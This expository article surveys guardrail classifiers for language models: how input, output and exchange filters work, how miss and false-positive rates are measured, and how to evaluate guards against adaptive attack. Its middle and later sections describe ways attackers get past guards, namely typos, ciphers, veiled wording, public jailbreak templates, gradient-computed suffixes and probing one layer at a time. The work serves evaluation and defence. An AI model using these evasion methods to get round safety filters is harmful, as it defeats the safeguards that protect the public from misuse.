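# Guardrail Classifiers for AI Models and How They Hold Against Adaptive Attack

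## What does a guardrail classifier do?

A guardrail classifier, or guard, is an AI model that checks what a user sends to another AI model, what that model writes back, or both. It scores how likely the text is to be harmful or malicious. When the score passes a set limit, the surrounding system blocks the request or cuts off the answer. The model that answers the user is called the target model, and it is usually a large language model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude.

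The guard in its present form dates from 2023, when Meta published Llama Guard. According to *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a newer guard, Llama Guard introduced the use of a language model to sort prompts and responses by a list of risks. Some companies now rely on guards to release a model at all. Anthropic at first let only a small number of vetted partners use models as strong as its Claude Fable 5. In 2026 it released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers running on every request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, it runs them because the model's skill in cybersecurity and biology could otherwise help people carry out large cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

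### Two requests, one harmless and one harmful

Suppose a user asks what a raised potassium value in a blood test means. An input filter, a guard that reads only the prompt, gives the prompt a low score, so it passes to the target model. As the model writes its response, an output filter, a guard that reads only the response, scores the text. This score also stays low, so the user gets the answer and sees no sign of either check. Some systems replace the output filter with an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt that produced it.

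A second user asks for working malware. The input filter's score exceeds the limit, and the system stops the request before the target model generates any text. In the simplest design, the user then gets a stock apology. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against misuse, treats this design as standard. On Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, Anthropic usually sends the same request to a weaker model instead. Offensive cybersecurity requests go to Claude Opus 4.8 and biology requests go to Opus 5. The user sees a notice of the switch, and the conversation stays on the weaker model unless the user changes it back.

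This fallback makes sense only if the danger depends on the model's strength as well as the topic. Anthropic argues that Opus 5 has less knowledge of biology than Fable 5, so it has less to offer a malicious user but can still give a decent reply to a student with an innocent question. Opus also has its own safeguards, so the request for malware may well fail a second time. Some requests are blocked outright instead of going to a second model, including attempts to extract the internal reasoning of Opus 5 and 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

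If the second user disguises the request well enough that the input filter scores it as harmless, the target model may still decline. If the model starts to comply, the output filter can stop the reply partway. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers who build on the models, tells them to treat the partial reply as incomplete and discard it. This keeps an honest developer from showing a broken answer, but it does less against an attacker, who has already received the text sent before the cut.

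The guards on Fable 5 also review everything the model reads, including stored memory, files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block.

### The guard and the model's own refusals

From the outside, it can be hard to tell whether a guard or the target model refused a request. Anthropic's programming interface returns the same "refusal" code for both, but a separate field names the classifier if one fired, according to Bricken, Murag and Grace's *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (2026). A trained refusal comes from the target model itself, which its developer has trained until it tends to decline certain requests. A guard is a second model with its own training, and its developer can replace it without changing the target model. Before Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology safeguards in August 2026, it spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's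 rules, producing new training data from them and retraining the classifier, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and detection of abuse after the fact as safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model. Published test results often cover only one of these. For example, OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, with the production classifiers switched off, so a good score is evidence about the trained refusals but not about the classifiers.

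### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to get help it is meant to refuse. The user is the attacker, and the harm lies in the content of the answer. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material the model reads while working for a user, such as a web page or an email, and it makes the model act against that user's wishes, so the user is the victim. OpenAI's system card calls this the "indirect" form and also counts a "direct" one, in which a user tries to override the instructions of the developer whose product they are using. The direct form overlaps with jailbreaking.

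The difference matters for filters because an injected instruction can be harmless as text. A request to forward a document is routine when it comes from the user but an attack when it comes from a stranger's web page. A guard that looks for dangerous subjects won't flag it. A prompt-injection detector has to look for commands to the model in places that should contain only data. Vendors often sell the two kinds of detection together, but a good result on one is no evidence about the other. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shields checks both user prompts and attached documents for attacks, and Google's Model Armor combines injection and jailbreak detection with filters for harmful content.

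### Four kinds of guard

The guards that need the least compute are small text encoders. An encoder takes in a whole text at once and outputs scores for a set of labels, without generating text. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) builds a guard on an encoder called ModernBERT-large and trains it on verdicts alone. Separate labels cover whether the request was harmful, whether the model complied, and whether the response was harmful. Meta's Prompt Guard, which screens prompts, is an older example. Most encoders have their labels fixed in training, but GLiGuard takes label names and descriptions as part of its input, so an operator can choose which of the supported checks to run on each request and get all the results in one pass.

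A second group consists of language models that developers have trained further to give safety verdicts. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), the first Llama Guard started from Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Llama Guard 3 from the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Meta has since added Llama Guard 4, which also reads images. Google's ShieldGemma family runs from 2 to 27 billion parameters. *Bielik Guard* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3Guard covers 119 languages and comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen3Guard also has a middle verdict, "controversial", between safe and unsafe, which an operator can treat strictly or leniently depending on the product.

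Some guards in this second group write out their reasoning before the verdict. If x is the text under review, r the written reasoning and y the verdict, such a guard first generates r from x and then y from both:

P(r, y | x) = P(r | x) · P(y | x, r)

An encoder computes P(y | x) directly, without the extra step. That step takes more time, and whether it improves accuracy is disputed.

An operator can also give a general language model a written policy and ask whether a text breaks it. The operator can then change the rules by editing the policy, whereas Anthropic had to retrain a classifier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a reasoning model built for this use. Running such a model on every message is slow, so operators tend to put a faster check in front of it. This arrangement is known as a cascade. The security vendor NeuralTrust describes one in OpenAI's GPT-5.6, where a fast classifier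 picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity and passes them to a "safety reasoner".

All of these guards work from text. The guard models that *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) uses for comparison, including ShieldGemma-2, had no access to the inner workings of the model they were guarding. An activation probe is a very small classifier that does, reading the target model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a prompt and writes a reply. Only someone who runs the target model can attach a probe, so a business that rents a model over the internet can't. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports such classifiers on Sol and Terra, the two larger models of that family, where they can intervene while the model is still writing an answer. According to NeuralTrust, an alarm pauses the text while a separate check determines whether to block it or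 let it resume.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Nearly every guard computes a score and compares it with a threshold. The score is a number, say between 0 and 1, that should be higher for more harmful text. The system blocks text whose score reaches the threshold. The guard can make two kinds of error, and the counts below, for an imaginary guard and 10,000 imaginary requests, show how people measure them.

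| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| All requests | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful requests that the guard lets through, here 10 of 100, or 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. The flag rate is the share of all requests that it flags, here 189 of 10,000, or 1.89%. More than half of the flagged requests are harmless. Harmful requests are rare in ordinary traffic, so even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones.

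Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. Anthropic set the boundary very cautiously when it launched Fable 5, blocking almost all biology queries, including a "safety margin" of questions that were very probably innocent. Its August update moved the boundary, but the company had also retrained the classifier to separate innocent questions from risky ones more finely. Moving the threshold alone only trades one kind of error for the other, while a better classifier can reduce both.

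A guard's miss rate also differs from the whole system's failure rate. Wang and colleagues call the miss rate on jailbreak attempts the "pass guardrail rate", and their attack success rate counts only the attempts that end in a harmful answer. If 30 of 100 attempts get past the guard and the target model refuses 20 of those, the miss rate is 30% and the attack success rate is 10%.

### The pipeline as a formula

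Write u for the prompt and w for the target model's response. Let a(u) be the input filter's score, b(w) the output filter's score, and α and β the two thresholds. The system returns w only if

a(u) < α and b(w) < β

and otherwise gives a refusal or passes the prompt to the fallback model. With an exchange classifier, b(u, w) takes the place of b(w). A jailbreak succeeds when both conditions hold and w is in fact harmful. The attacker therefore needs a prompt that looks innocent to the first filter and still draws out a harmful response, and that response has to look innocent to the second.

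Adding a filter with a fixed threshold can only shrink the set of exchanges that get through, including harmless ones. If two filters each wrongly block 1% of harmless exchanges, together they block between 1% and 2%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) defines three ideal properties of a guard. It treats a guard as a function F(u, w) that equals 1 when the guard blocks a response and 0 when it lets the response pass, and a policy as a set of forbidden outputs. A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output that the target model can produce, on every prompt. It is permissive if it passes every permitted output, and exact if it is both sound and permissive. A guard can trivially be sound by blocking everything, or permissive by blocking nothing. Covering every prompt is the demanding part of the definition, because a guard that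 misses nothing on a thousand test prompts could still miss forbidden outputs on other prompts.

### Why a filter invites adaptive attack

An adaptive attacker searches for those other prompts by revising each attempt in response to the particular defence. A static test uses a fixed set of attack prompts collected beforehand. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card reports both kinds of test for the bare model, and its adaptive attackers can probe the model, react to its answers and change strategy over several turns. Filters are suited to adaptive attack because the attacker can learn from the verdict on each attempt, and retrying is usually easy. Against the imaginary guard above, with its 10% miss rate, ten unrelated attempts would get past at least once about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and an attacker who learns from the failures should do better.

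Anthropic's interface names the policy area behind most blocks. Honest developers need this information, but attackers can presumably use it too. To make mass probing more expensive, the company charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, including those that trigger the biology classifier. Defenders can adapt too. After Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique, though by its account the technique had opened up only routine defensive work. Any attack results from before that change came from a slightly different system.

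## How is resistance to an adaptive attacker measured?

The usual measure of a guard's resistance is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of harmful goals, on which an attack succeeds. A low ASR on a static test may mean the guard is strong, or only that its developers had already trained it on similar prompts. Static tests mostly contain attacks that worked on earlier models, but an adaptive attacker can keep trying new ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences. Their ASR exceeded 90% against most of the defences, although most had near-zero rates in their original evaluations.

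A bigger static test doesn't solve this problem. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, written for the safety organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran 1,500 combinations of known jailbreak techniques against commercial models, with every combination fixed in advance, including any follow-up messages. They left out methods that revise an attack against the live target, which can be particularly effective against the strongest systems, because they cost too much to run at that scale. Failing the test is therefore a clear sign of weakness, but a model that passes may still fall to an adaptive attacker.

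### What the attacker can see

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can calculate which changes to a prompt would lower a guard's score. Anyone who attacks an open guard such as Llama Guard has this access. A black-box attacker with scores can only submit text, but sees the score for each attempt and can tell whether a blocked attempt came closer to passing than the one before. The most restricted attacker sees only the final output, which for a guard is "blocked" or "not blocked". When Nasr and colleagues tested filters, their search program received the filter's confidence score as well as its verdict, which is more than an outsider learns from a product that simply refuses.

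Security researchers traditionally assume that the attacker knows a defence's design, since secrets leak. Against MELON, a defence against prompt injection, the search program succeeded 76% of the time without this knowledge and 95% with it.

When a system has several layers, it also matters whether the attacker can tell which one blocked a request. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth et al., 2025) calls a system separable if the attacker can query each layer on its own, for instance because the provider also offers its filter as a moderation service. In a semi-separable system, the attacker can query only the whole system but can see which layer refused. In an inseparable one, all refusals look the same. An attacker who can tell which layer refused can work on one layer at a time, and *STACK* showed that this can defeat a set of filters that had stopped ordinary attacks. Anthropic's interface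 names the classifier behind a refusal, so the system is semi-separable for its users.

### Budgets, people and programs

Test budgets vary widely. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) allowed at most ten queries for each harmful request. Nasr and colleagues allowed their search program 800 queries per scenario, though it mostly stopped improving after 100 to 200. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's paid red-teamers sent about 198,000 queries to one version of the company's classifiers over an estimated 1,736 hours, for rewards of up to $35,000.

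Human attackers and attack programs are hard to compare. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants and compared their results with the search program's on 29 scenarios. Each scenario had at least one participant who succeeded, while the program succeeded on 69% of them. But this compares the combined results of many people with a single run of the program. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the program.

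In the same competition, the success rate per submission was a poor measure of resistance. On many challenges fewer than 5% of submissions worked, yet participants beat every challenge. In one comparison, the rate was higher with Meta's Prompt Guard than with no defence for five of the six models. A filter that only blocks submissions is unlikely to help an attacker, so the difference probably came from who entered each challenge and how hard they tried.

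### Six measures that can disagree

Suppose a red team attacks two systems, A and B, with the same ten harmful questions. It makes ten times as many attempts on System B as on System A, and divides its attempts on each system equally among the questions. In this example, a universal jailbreak is a strategy that works on at least six of the ten questions.

| | System A | System B | Which looks stronger? |
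|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 10,000 | |
| Successful attempts | 40 | 100 | |
| ASR per attempt | 4% | 1% | B |
| ASR after 100 attempts at each question | 60% | 80% | A |
| Universal jailbreaks found | 1 | 2 | A |
| Universal jailbreaks per thousand queries | 1 | 0.2 | B |
| Hours to first success | 3 | 1 | A |
| Dollars per successful attempt | $50 | $100 | B |

The ASR per attempt is the easiest measure to calculate and the easiest to misread. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, 100 attempts at System A's 4% ASR would break 98% of the questions (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰). In the actual test, 100 attempts broke only 60%, because every attempt failed on four of the ten questions while the other six were easy to break. This calculation overestimates the ASR after k attempts when questions differ in difficulty, and can underestimate it when the attacker learns from failures.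 Testers therefore have to measure it directly.

Universal jailbreaks matter most for severe misuse, since someone trying to build a weapon needs answers to many questions. Definitions of a universal jailbreak vary. Timm and colleagues require one jailbreak to work on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in a domain, such as chemistry. To save money, they first try each candidate on eight requests and drop it if fewer than four succeed. A jailbreak that works 75% of the time would pass this first test about 97% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues count a "high-risk vulnerability" when an attack gets detailed answers to more than five of eight questions, and they look separately for attacks that get answers to all eight.

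Any such count grows with testers' effort. System B has more universal jailbreaks because testers made ten times as many attempts on it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use discoveries per thousand queries as their main measure. This corrects for the number of queries but gives an expert's carefully planned query the same weight as a novice's guess. Another measure, hours to first success, depends heavily on one person's skill and luck, and the red-teamers in Anthropic's programme reported their own hours.

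The dollar cost per successful attack is the measure closest to what an attacker cares about. Timm and colleagues estimate that the cost of finding one universal jailbreak differs more than a hundredfold between frontier models. Their figures apply to an attacker who already has the researchers' tools, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting what an attacker would actually spend.

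### Measuring cost in computation

Prices change, and attacks that use the same number of queries can need very different amounts of computation, so Ehghaghi and colleagues count arithmetic operations. Running a model with N parameters over L tokens (the word fragments that models process) takes about 2NL operations. They add up the operations for the target model, any model that helps write the attack, and the model that judges the answers. They then plot the share of harmful requests on which the attack has succeeded against the average computation used so far. They take two measures from this "risk-compute curve", the computation needed to reach 50% success and the average efficiency, which is how much risk rises per unit of computation.

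These figures can distinguish attacks that have the same ASR. Three attacks on the base version of Tulu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, all reached 100% ASR within ten queries. To reach 50%, an attack using ready-made templates needed 9.2 trillion operations, while one using the model's gradients needed 59.3 trillion. The gradient attack needed twenty times as many operations on the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 as on the 0.5-billion-parameter version, but the template attack needed only 2.8 times as many. An attacker would use the template attack because it needs less compute, so the larger model is less protected than the gradient result suggests.

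Ehghaghi and colleagues tested small open models without separate guards, and none of their attacks adapted to a particular defence. Their results support the method but give no estimate of how much more effort an attack takes when a guard is present. Counting operations also leaves out human labour, which is probably the main expense in a programme like Anthropic's.

Researchers disagree about whether an attack's cost should count when measuring resistance. Nasr and colleagues give their attackers ample computing power, and argue that a defence isn't truly secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. Ehghaghi and colleagues reply, in effect, that real attackers have limited budgets, so making attacks expensive can protect as well as making them rare. For guards, how much protection expense gives depends largely on whether an attack can be reused. The finder of a universal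 jailbreak bears the cost of finding it once, and then anyone with a copy can use it for almost nothing until the provider blocks it.

### Getting past the guard and getting useful help

An attack that gets past a guard may still produce a poor answer, because the obfuscation that evades the guard can also make the target model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without obfuscation, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the first attack removed most of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about half.

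Defenders can't rely on this loss. Given the gap between the two attacks, Cunningham and colleagues worry that others could do less damage. Timm and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues, which found that the loss disappears as models become more capable.

Testers often use a rubric to grade whether an answer would really help an attacker. In Anthropic's version, a model without safeguards first answers each harmful question. Other models turn these answers into a rubric, a list of the specific information that a harmful answer should contain, and then check each red-teamer's result against it. An answer counts as harmful if it earns at least half the unguarded model's score. Timm and colleagues also require the answer to comply with the request and address the attacker's original goal. The last requirement excludes attacks that distort a request so much that the model answers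 a different question. Timm and colleagues don't check whether the information is correct, so a detailed but wrong answer can count as a success.

### Errors by automated judges

Since people can't read hundreds of thousands of answers, another AI model usually grades them. Timm and colleagues compared their automated graders with human labels on 600 answers and found 89.0% agreement. The graders marked 2.3% of the failed jailbreaks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. These errors make models look somewhat safer than they are.

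Other judges do far worse. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran four judges on the same 596 answers. The precision of a judge is the share of the answers it flags that are truly harmful, and its recall is the share of harmful answers that it flags. The ASR that a judge produces is therefore

reported ASR = true ASR × recall / precision

Human labelers marked about 45% of the answers as harmful. Gao's precision and recall figures imply the following results for the same answers.

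| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier from the HarmBench test suite | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

Gao suggests multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier this gives 44%, close to the human figure. This correction doesn't help with the Qwen judges, whose main fault is missing most of the harm. The three general models were small and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so larger judges may well do better. Even so, an ASR without the judge's error rates is hard to interpret.

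Repeated attempts make false alarms more serious. Suppose a judge wrongly calls 2.3% of harmless answers harmful, and its errors are independent. After 100 attempts at a question, it would report at least one success about 90% of the time, even if the target model never gave harmful help. Real judges probably make fewer mistakes on plain refusals, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) found a similar distortion. In one comparison, an attack that generates many answers and keeps the most harmful-looking one had the highest ASR before correction for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards. The paper also found that judges agreed with people only slightly more often than chance, but people had labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged. This left out the easy refusals, so judges should do better on ordinary output. Requiring one jailbreak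 to work on most of 72 requests guards against this problem, because a few false alarms can't make a jailbreak count as universal.

Errors that a guard and a judge share are harder to notice. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that an output filter similar to the judge can get an almost perfect score, because it blocks the same outputs the judge would have counted as successful attacks. If the filter and the judge are the same model, the defence looks perfectly safe no matter what gets through.

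### The statistics of rare failures

A test that finds no successful attack still leaves room for some. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If 1,000 attempts all fail, the "rule of three" gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the true success rate. At that rate, an attacker who made another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

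The bound applies only to the pool the testers sampled from. Timm and colleagues picked 1,000 of their attacks at random from more than 100 million possible combinations. If none of the 1,000 was a universal jailbreak, as much as 0.3% of the pool, or more than 300,000 attacks, could still work. An expert chose the other 500, which makes them a tougher test, but the rule doesn't apply to them because they aren't a random sample. The rule also implies that if n attempts at c dollars each all fail, a success by the same method probably costs at least cn/3 dollars on average.

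When testers find only a few successful attacks, they need an interval around the count. A 95% Poisson interval, which treats successes as rare, independent events, gives the range of average rates reasonably compatible with the observed count. Anthropic's red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to an older system and one in 198,000 queries to a newer one. The observed rate fell by almost three-quarters, from 18.7 to 5.1 per million queries, but the intervals overlap, at about 10 to 32 per million for the older system and 0.1 to 28 for the newer. If the two systems were equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the newer one would still occur about 15% of the time.

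The real uncertainty is larger, because the queries weren't independent. A red-teamer may send thousands of variations on one idea. Anthropic also changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions between the two campaigns.

Both calculations are valid only if future attacks come from the same pool as the tested ones. An adaptive attacker looks for attacks outside that pool, and one published jailbreak can make a rare success routine. The system can also change, and Rando and colleagues note that companies often update closed models without announcing it.

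In Anthropic's tests of another version of its classifiers, red-teamers made 569,000 queries and found no jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in enough detail. By the rule of three, the rate of such jailbreaks would be below about five per million queries. Experts outside the reward programme, and therefore outside this pool of attackers, still found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

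## How accurate are guard models on fixed tests?

On recent public tests, the best open guards catch about nine in ten harmful prompts and wrongly flag 4% to 9% of harmless ones. Many widely used guards do much worse. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 18 guards on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts from two public collections. They had four small models answer the prompts and kept the reasoning each model wrote before answering. Three larger models then labelled every text safe or unsafe by majority vote.

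The scores below are F1 scores, which combine a guard's precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A perfect guard scores 100.

| Guard | Prompts | Written reasoning | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard, 8B | 91.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 88.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 8B | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 87.0 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 73.1 | 63.1 | 66.0 |
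| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 66.5 | 50.7 | 62.9 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 60.5 | 59.0 | 57.9 |
| Average of all 18 | 75.8 | 66.3 | 70.5 |

These scores are less impressive than they look. Since 57% of the prompts were harmful, a guard that flagged every prompt would have a precision of 57%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 73. Llama Guard 3 only matches that F1, and Llama Guard 4 scores lower. Both are still more useful than a guard that flags every prompt, because their errors are mostly harmful prompts they fail to flag, but F1 doesn't reflect this difference.

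The same guard can also score very differently from one test to the next. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report by the company Astroware AI on its own guard, compares open guards on seven public sets of prompts. Llama Guard 4's F1 ranges from 51 on ToxicChat, which consists of real conversations, to 98 on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 blatantly dangerous requests. The largest Qwen3Guard model ranges from 69 to 100. Astroware's smallest guard averages 90.9, higher than any competitor, though the company chose the tests.

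### Errors that are disagreements about the rules

Some of a guard's apparent errors are mistakes in the test. Astroware reviewed 1,420 of its guard's failures and judged that 51.5% were mislabelled prompts. One such prompt, labelled harmful, asked for twenty paraphrases of "I hate you". Correcting the labels cut the smaller guard's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. But the company judged each case by the rulebook it had used to train the guard, so the corrections probably favoured its own product.

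Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, gathered 32,460 samples from nine existing datasets and relabelled them under one set of 15 harm categories. Three AI models agreed on both the safe-or-unsafe verdict and the category for only 62% of the samples, and people settled the rest. Off-the-shelf guards got 45% to 77% of the verdicts right. After further training on the new labels, guards from the same families all reached 87% to 89%. Even the smallest Llama Guard 3 rose from 45% to 88%, so much of the original shortfall probably came from different definitions of harm.

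The training helped less with unfamiliar material. The retrained Qwen3Guard-8B's F1 for harmful content fell from 91 to 37 on the two of nine sources that Mo and colleagues held back. Part of this fall is due to a smaller share of harmful samples, which lowers F1 even if the guard's error rates stay the same. The published scores imply that about 60% of samples were harmful in the first test and between 15% and 24% in the second. A guard with a 10% miss rate and a 10% false-positive rate has an F1 of 92 when 60% of samples are harmful, but only 73 when 15% are. The scores also imply that the guard's recall dropped from over 90% to 35% or less, which the smaller share of harmful samples can't explain.

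### Altered requests and known jailbreaks

Changing a request's form while keeping its meaning is a simple way to test whether a guard has learned to recognise harm. Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 13 guards this way, along with two versions of the general model Mistral 7B set up to act as guards. They used the 100 harmful requests from SimpleSafetyTests, with 100 harmless requests as a control. They altered both sets with typing errors, disguised keywords and ciphers, and rewrote the harmful requests in veiled language. They also placed requests inside published jailbreaks.

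Llama Guard 3 8B missed 1% of the original harmful requests. It missed 20% when each request contained the kind of typing error that worked best for that request, and 32% when the requests used veiled language. Most of the guards failed completely on requests written in cipher, although many target models can decode them.

IBM's Granite Guardian models did much better on harmful requests with typing errors, missing at most 5%. But they also flagged 92% to 99% of the harmless control requests when Bassani and Sanchez replaced letters with similar-looking characters. The models seem to have learned to treat odd spelling as a sign of danger, which would have looked like robustness in a test with only harmful prompts.

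The known jailbreaks included 84 templates from online forums. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 10% of the harmful requests in these templates on average, but for each of the 100 requests, at least one template got past it. The same was true of eight other models. An attacker who works through a public list would therefore succeed against them without adapting anything. Another attack in the study was adaptive because it used each guard's weights to compute a suffix for that guard. A one-token suffix defeated the guards 44.5% of the time on average.

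### Public prompts and newly written ones

Guard developers can train on public jailbreaks, possibly including the test prompts themselves, so new prompts should be a harder test. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) ran ten guards on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Public datasets supplied 1,300 of the prompts, and the other 145 were new, most of which were harmful requests framed as ordinary business or research. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

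The two sets aren't directly comparable, however. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a guard that rarely flags anything scores higher on the public set. The last two columns below show the estimated share of harmful prompts each guard caught in each set, assuming it handled harmless prompts equally well in both.

| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
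|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard, 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

For Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, the gap is just as large on harmful prompts alone. For Llama Guard 3 it nearly disappears, because that guard missed most of the harmful prompts in both sets. Young recommends Granite Guardian 3.2 for its small gap, but it caught only half of the harmful prompts in each set. In 11% of cases, it replied to the prompt instead of giving a verdict, sometimes with the harmful content it should have blocked.

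Young suggests that the guards may have seen the public prompts in training (contamination), but acknowledges that the test can't prove it. The new prompts also differ from the public ones because Young wrote them to be hard to recognise, and some are ambiguous. In one, a person claiming to work for a vendor asks how to get access to a vendor database. A guard that flagged this would also flag real vendors. The new set is also small, so its results have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

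A cleaner test would change the prompts but keep their difficulty constant. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes one in mathematics, for which researchers at Scale AI wrote new school-level problems to match a well-known public set. Some leading models did about equally well on both sets, while certain Phi and Mistral models did clearly worse on the new one. Even this design can't rule out every other cause of a lower score, and Young's prompts were not matched for difficulty.

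Bassani and Sanchez came closer to a matched test for guards. They reworded one well-known jailbreak template but kept its logic. With the most effective rewording for each request, the 2-billion-parameter Granite Guardian 3 missed 98% of the harmful requests, up from none with the original template. It had also flagged all 100 harmless requests inside the original template, so its flags apparently depended on the template and not the request. The new wording was harder for all the models, and plain Mistral's misses also rose, from 70% to 100%. Still, Granite's jump is hard to explain unless its training included this template or a very similar one.

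This is good evidence that guards learn the style of known attacks, but it doesn't show that they memorised test questions. *GuardNet* (2026) does claim memorisation for a widely used Protect AI detector, which had a perfect F1 on a test that overlapped with public data and an F1 of zero on another set, JBB-Behaviors. But that set consists of plainly worded harmful requests, and the detector is built to find prompt injection, where commands are hidden in the text. The zero could therefore reflect the difference in task.

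New benchmarks can reuse prompts that guard developers have already seen. Wu and colleagues published their benchmark in 2026, but its harmful prompts come from S-Eval, a public set from 2025. Five of S-Eval's authors also worked on YuFeng-XGuard, the guard with the best scores on reasoning and responses. They knew the material better than their competitors did, though this doesn't mean that they trained the guard on the test prompts.

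### A general model against a specialised guard

If specialised training teaches a guard mainly the style of its training data, a general model with good instructions might do as well. McKenzie and colleagues tested this with two guards built on the same model, Google's Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters. One was ShieldGemma, which Google had trained further for safety verdicts. The other was Gemma 2 itself, with a few worked examples in its prompt and an instruction to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a text was harmful. If z(yes) and z(no) are the raw values that the model assigns to the two answers, the guard's score is

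s = e^z(yes) / (e^z(yes) + e^z(no))

This gives an ordinary chat model a score between 0 and 1.

Each guard filtered Qwen3-14B's inputs and outputs during three known attacks that don't adapt to the filters. An attack succeeded on a question if any of its repeated attempts produced a fully harmful answer. On 313 questions covering many kinds of harm, the most effective attack, which rephrases requests persuasively, succeeded on 65% with no guard, 24% with ShieldGemma and 12% with Gemma 2. On a second set, limited to requests that could contribute to severe harm, it succeeded on 99% with no guard, 84% with Llama Guard 4, 13% with ShieldGemma and 0% with Gemma 2.

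The team set every pipeline's thresholds so that it refused 15% of benign queries, which favours the defender and which the team calls impractically high. Gemma 2 reached its zero with a threshold that blocked any response scoring above 0.011. At thresholds practical for a real product, both guards would miss more, and their order might change. An attack designed for the pipeline's layers later succeeded on 71% of the same severe requests, so the zero does not mean that the pipeline was secure.

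ShieldGemma's training may also have been too narrow for this test, as it covers only sexually explicit, dangerous, hateful and harassing content. The result therefore shows that specialised training doesn't guarantee an advantage, but it doesn't show that such training is useless.

A guard's accuracy can also depend heavily on how its instructions are worded. Young tried seven prompt formats with five guards. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by one percentage point, but the smallest ShieldGemma's ranged from 49% to 69%. This may help explain why ShieldGemma looks overcautious in Wu and colleagues' results but lax in Young's. In Young's tests, its two versions passed about 95% of harmless prompts and missed more than half of the harmful ones.

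### Languages

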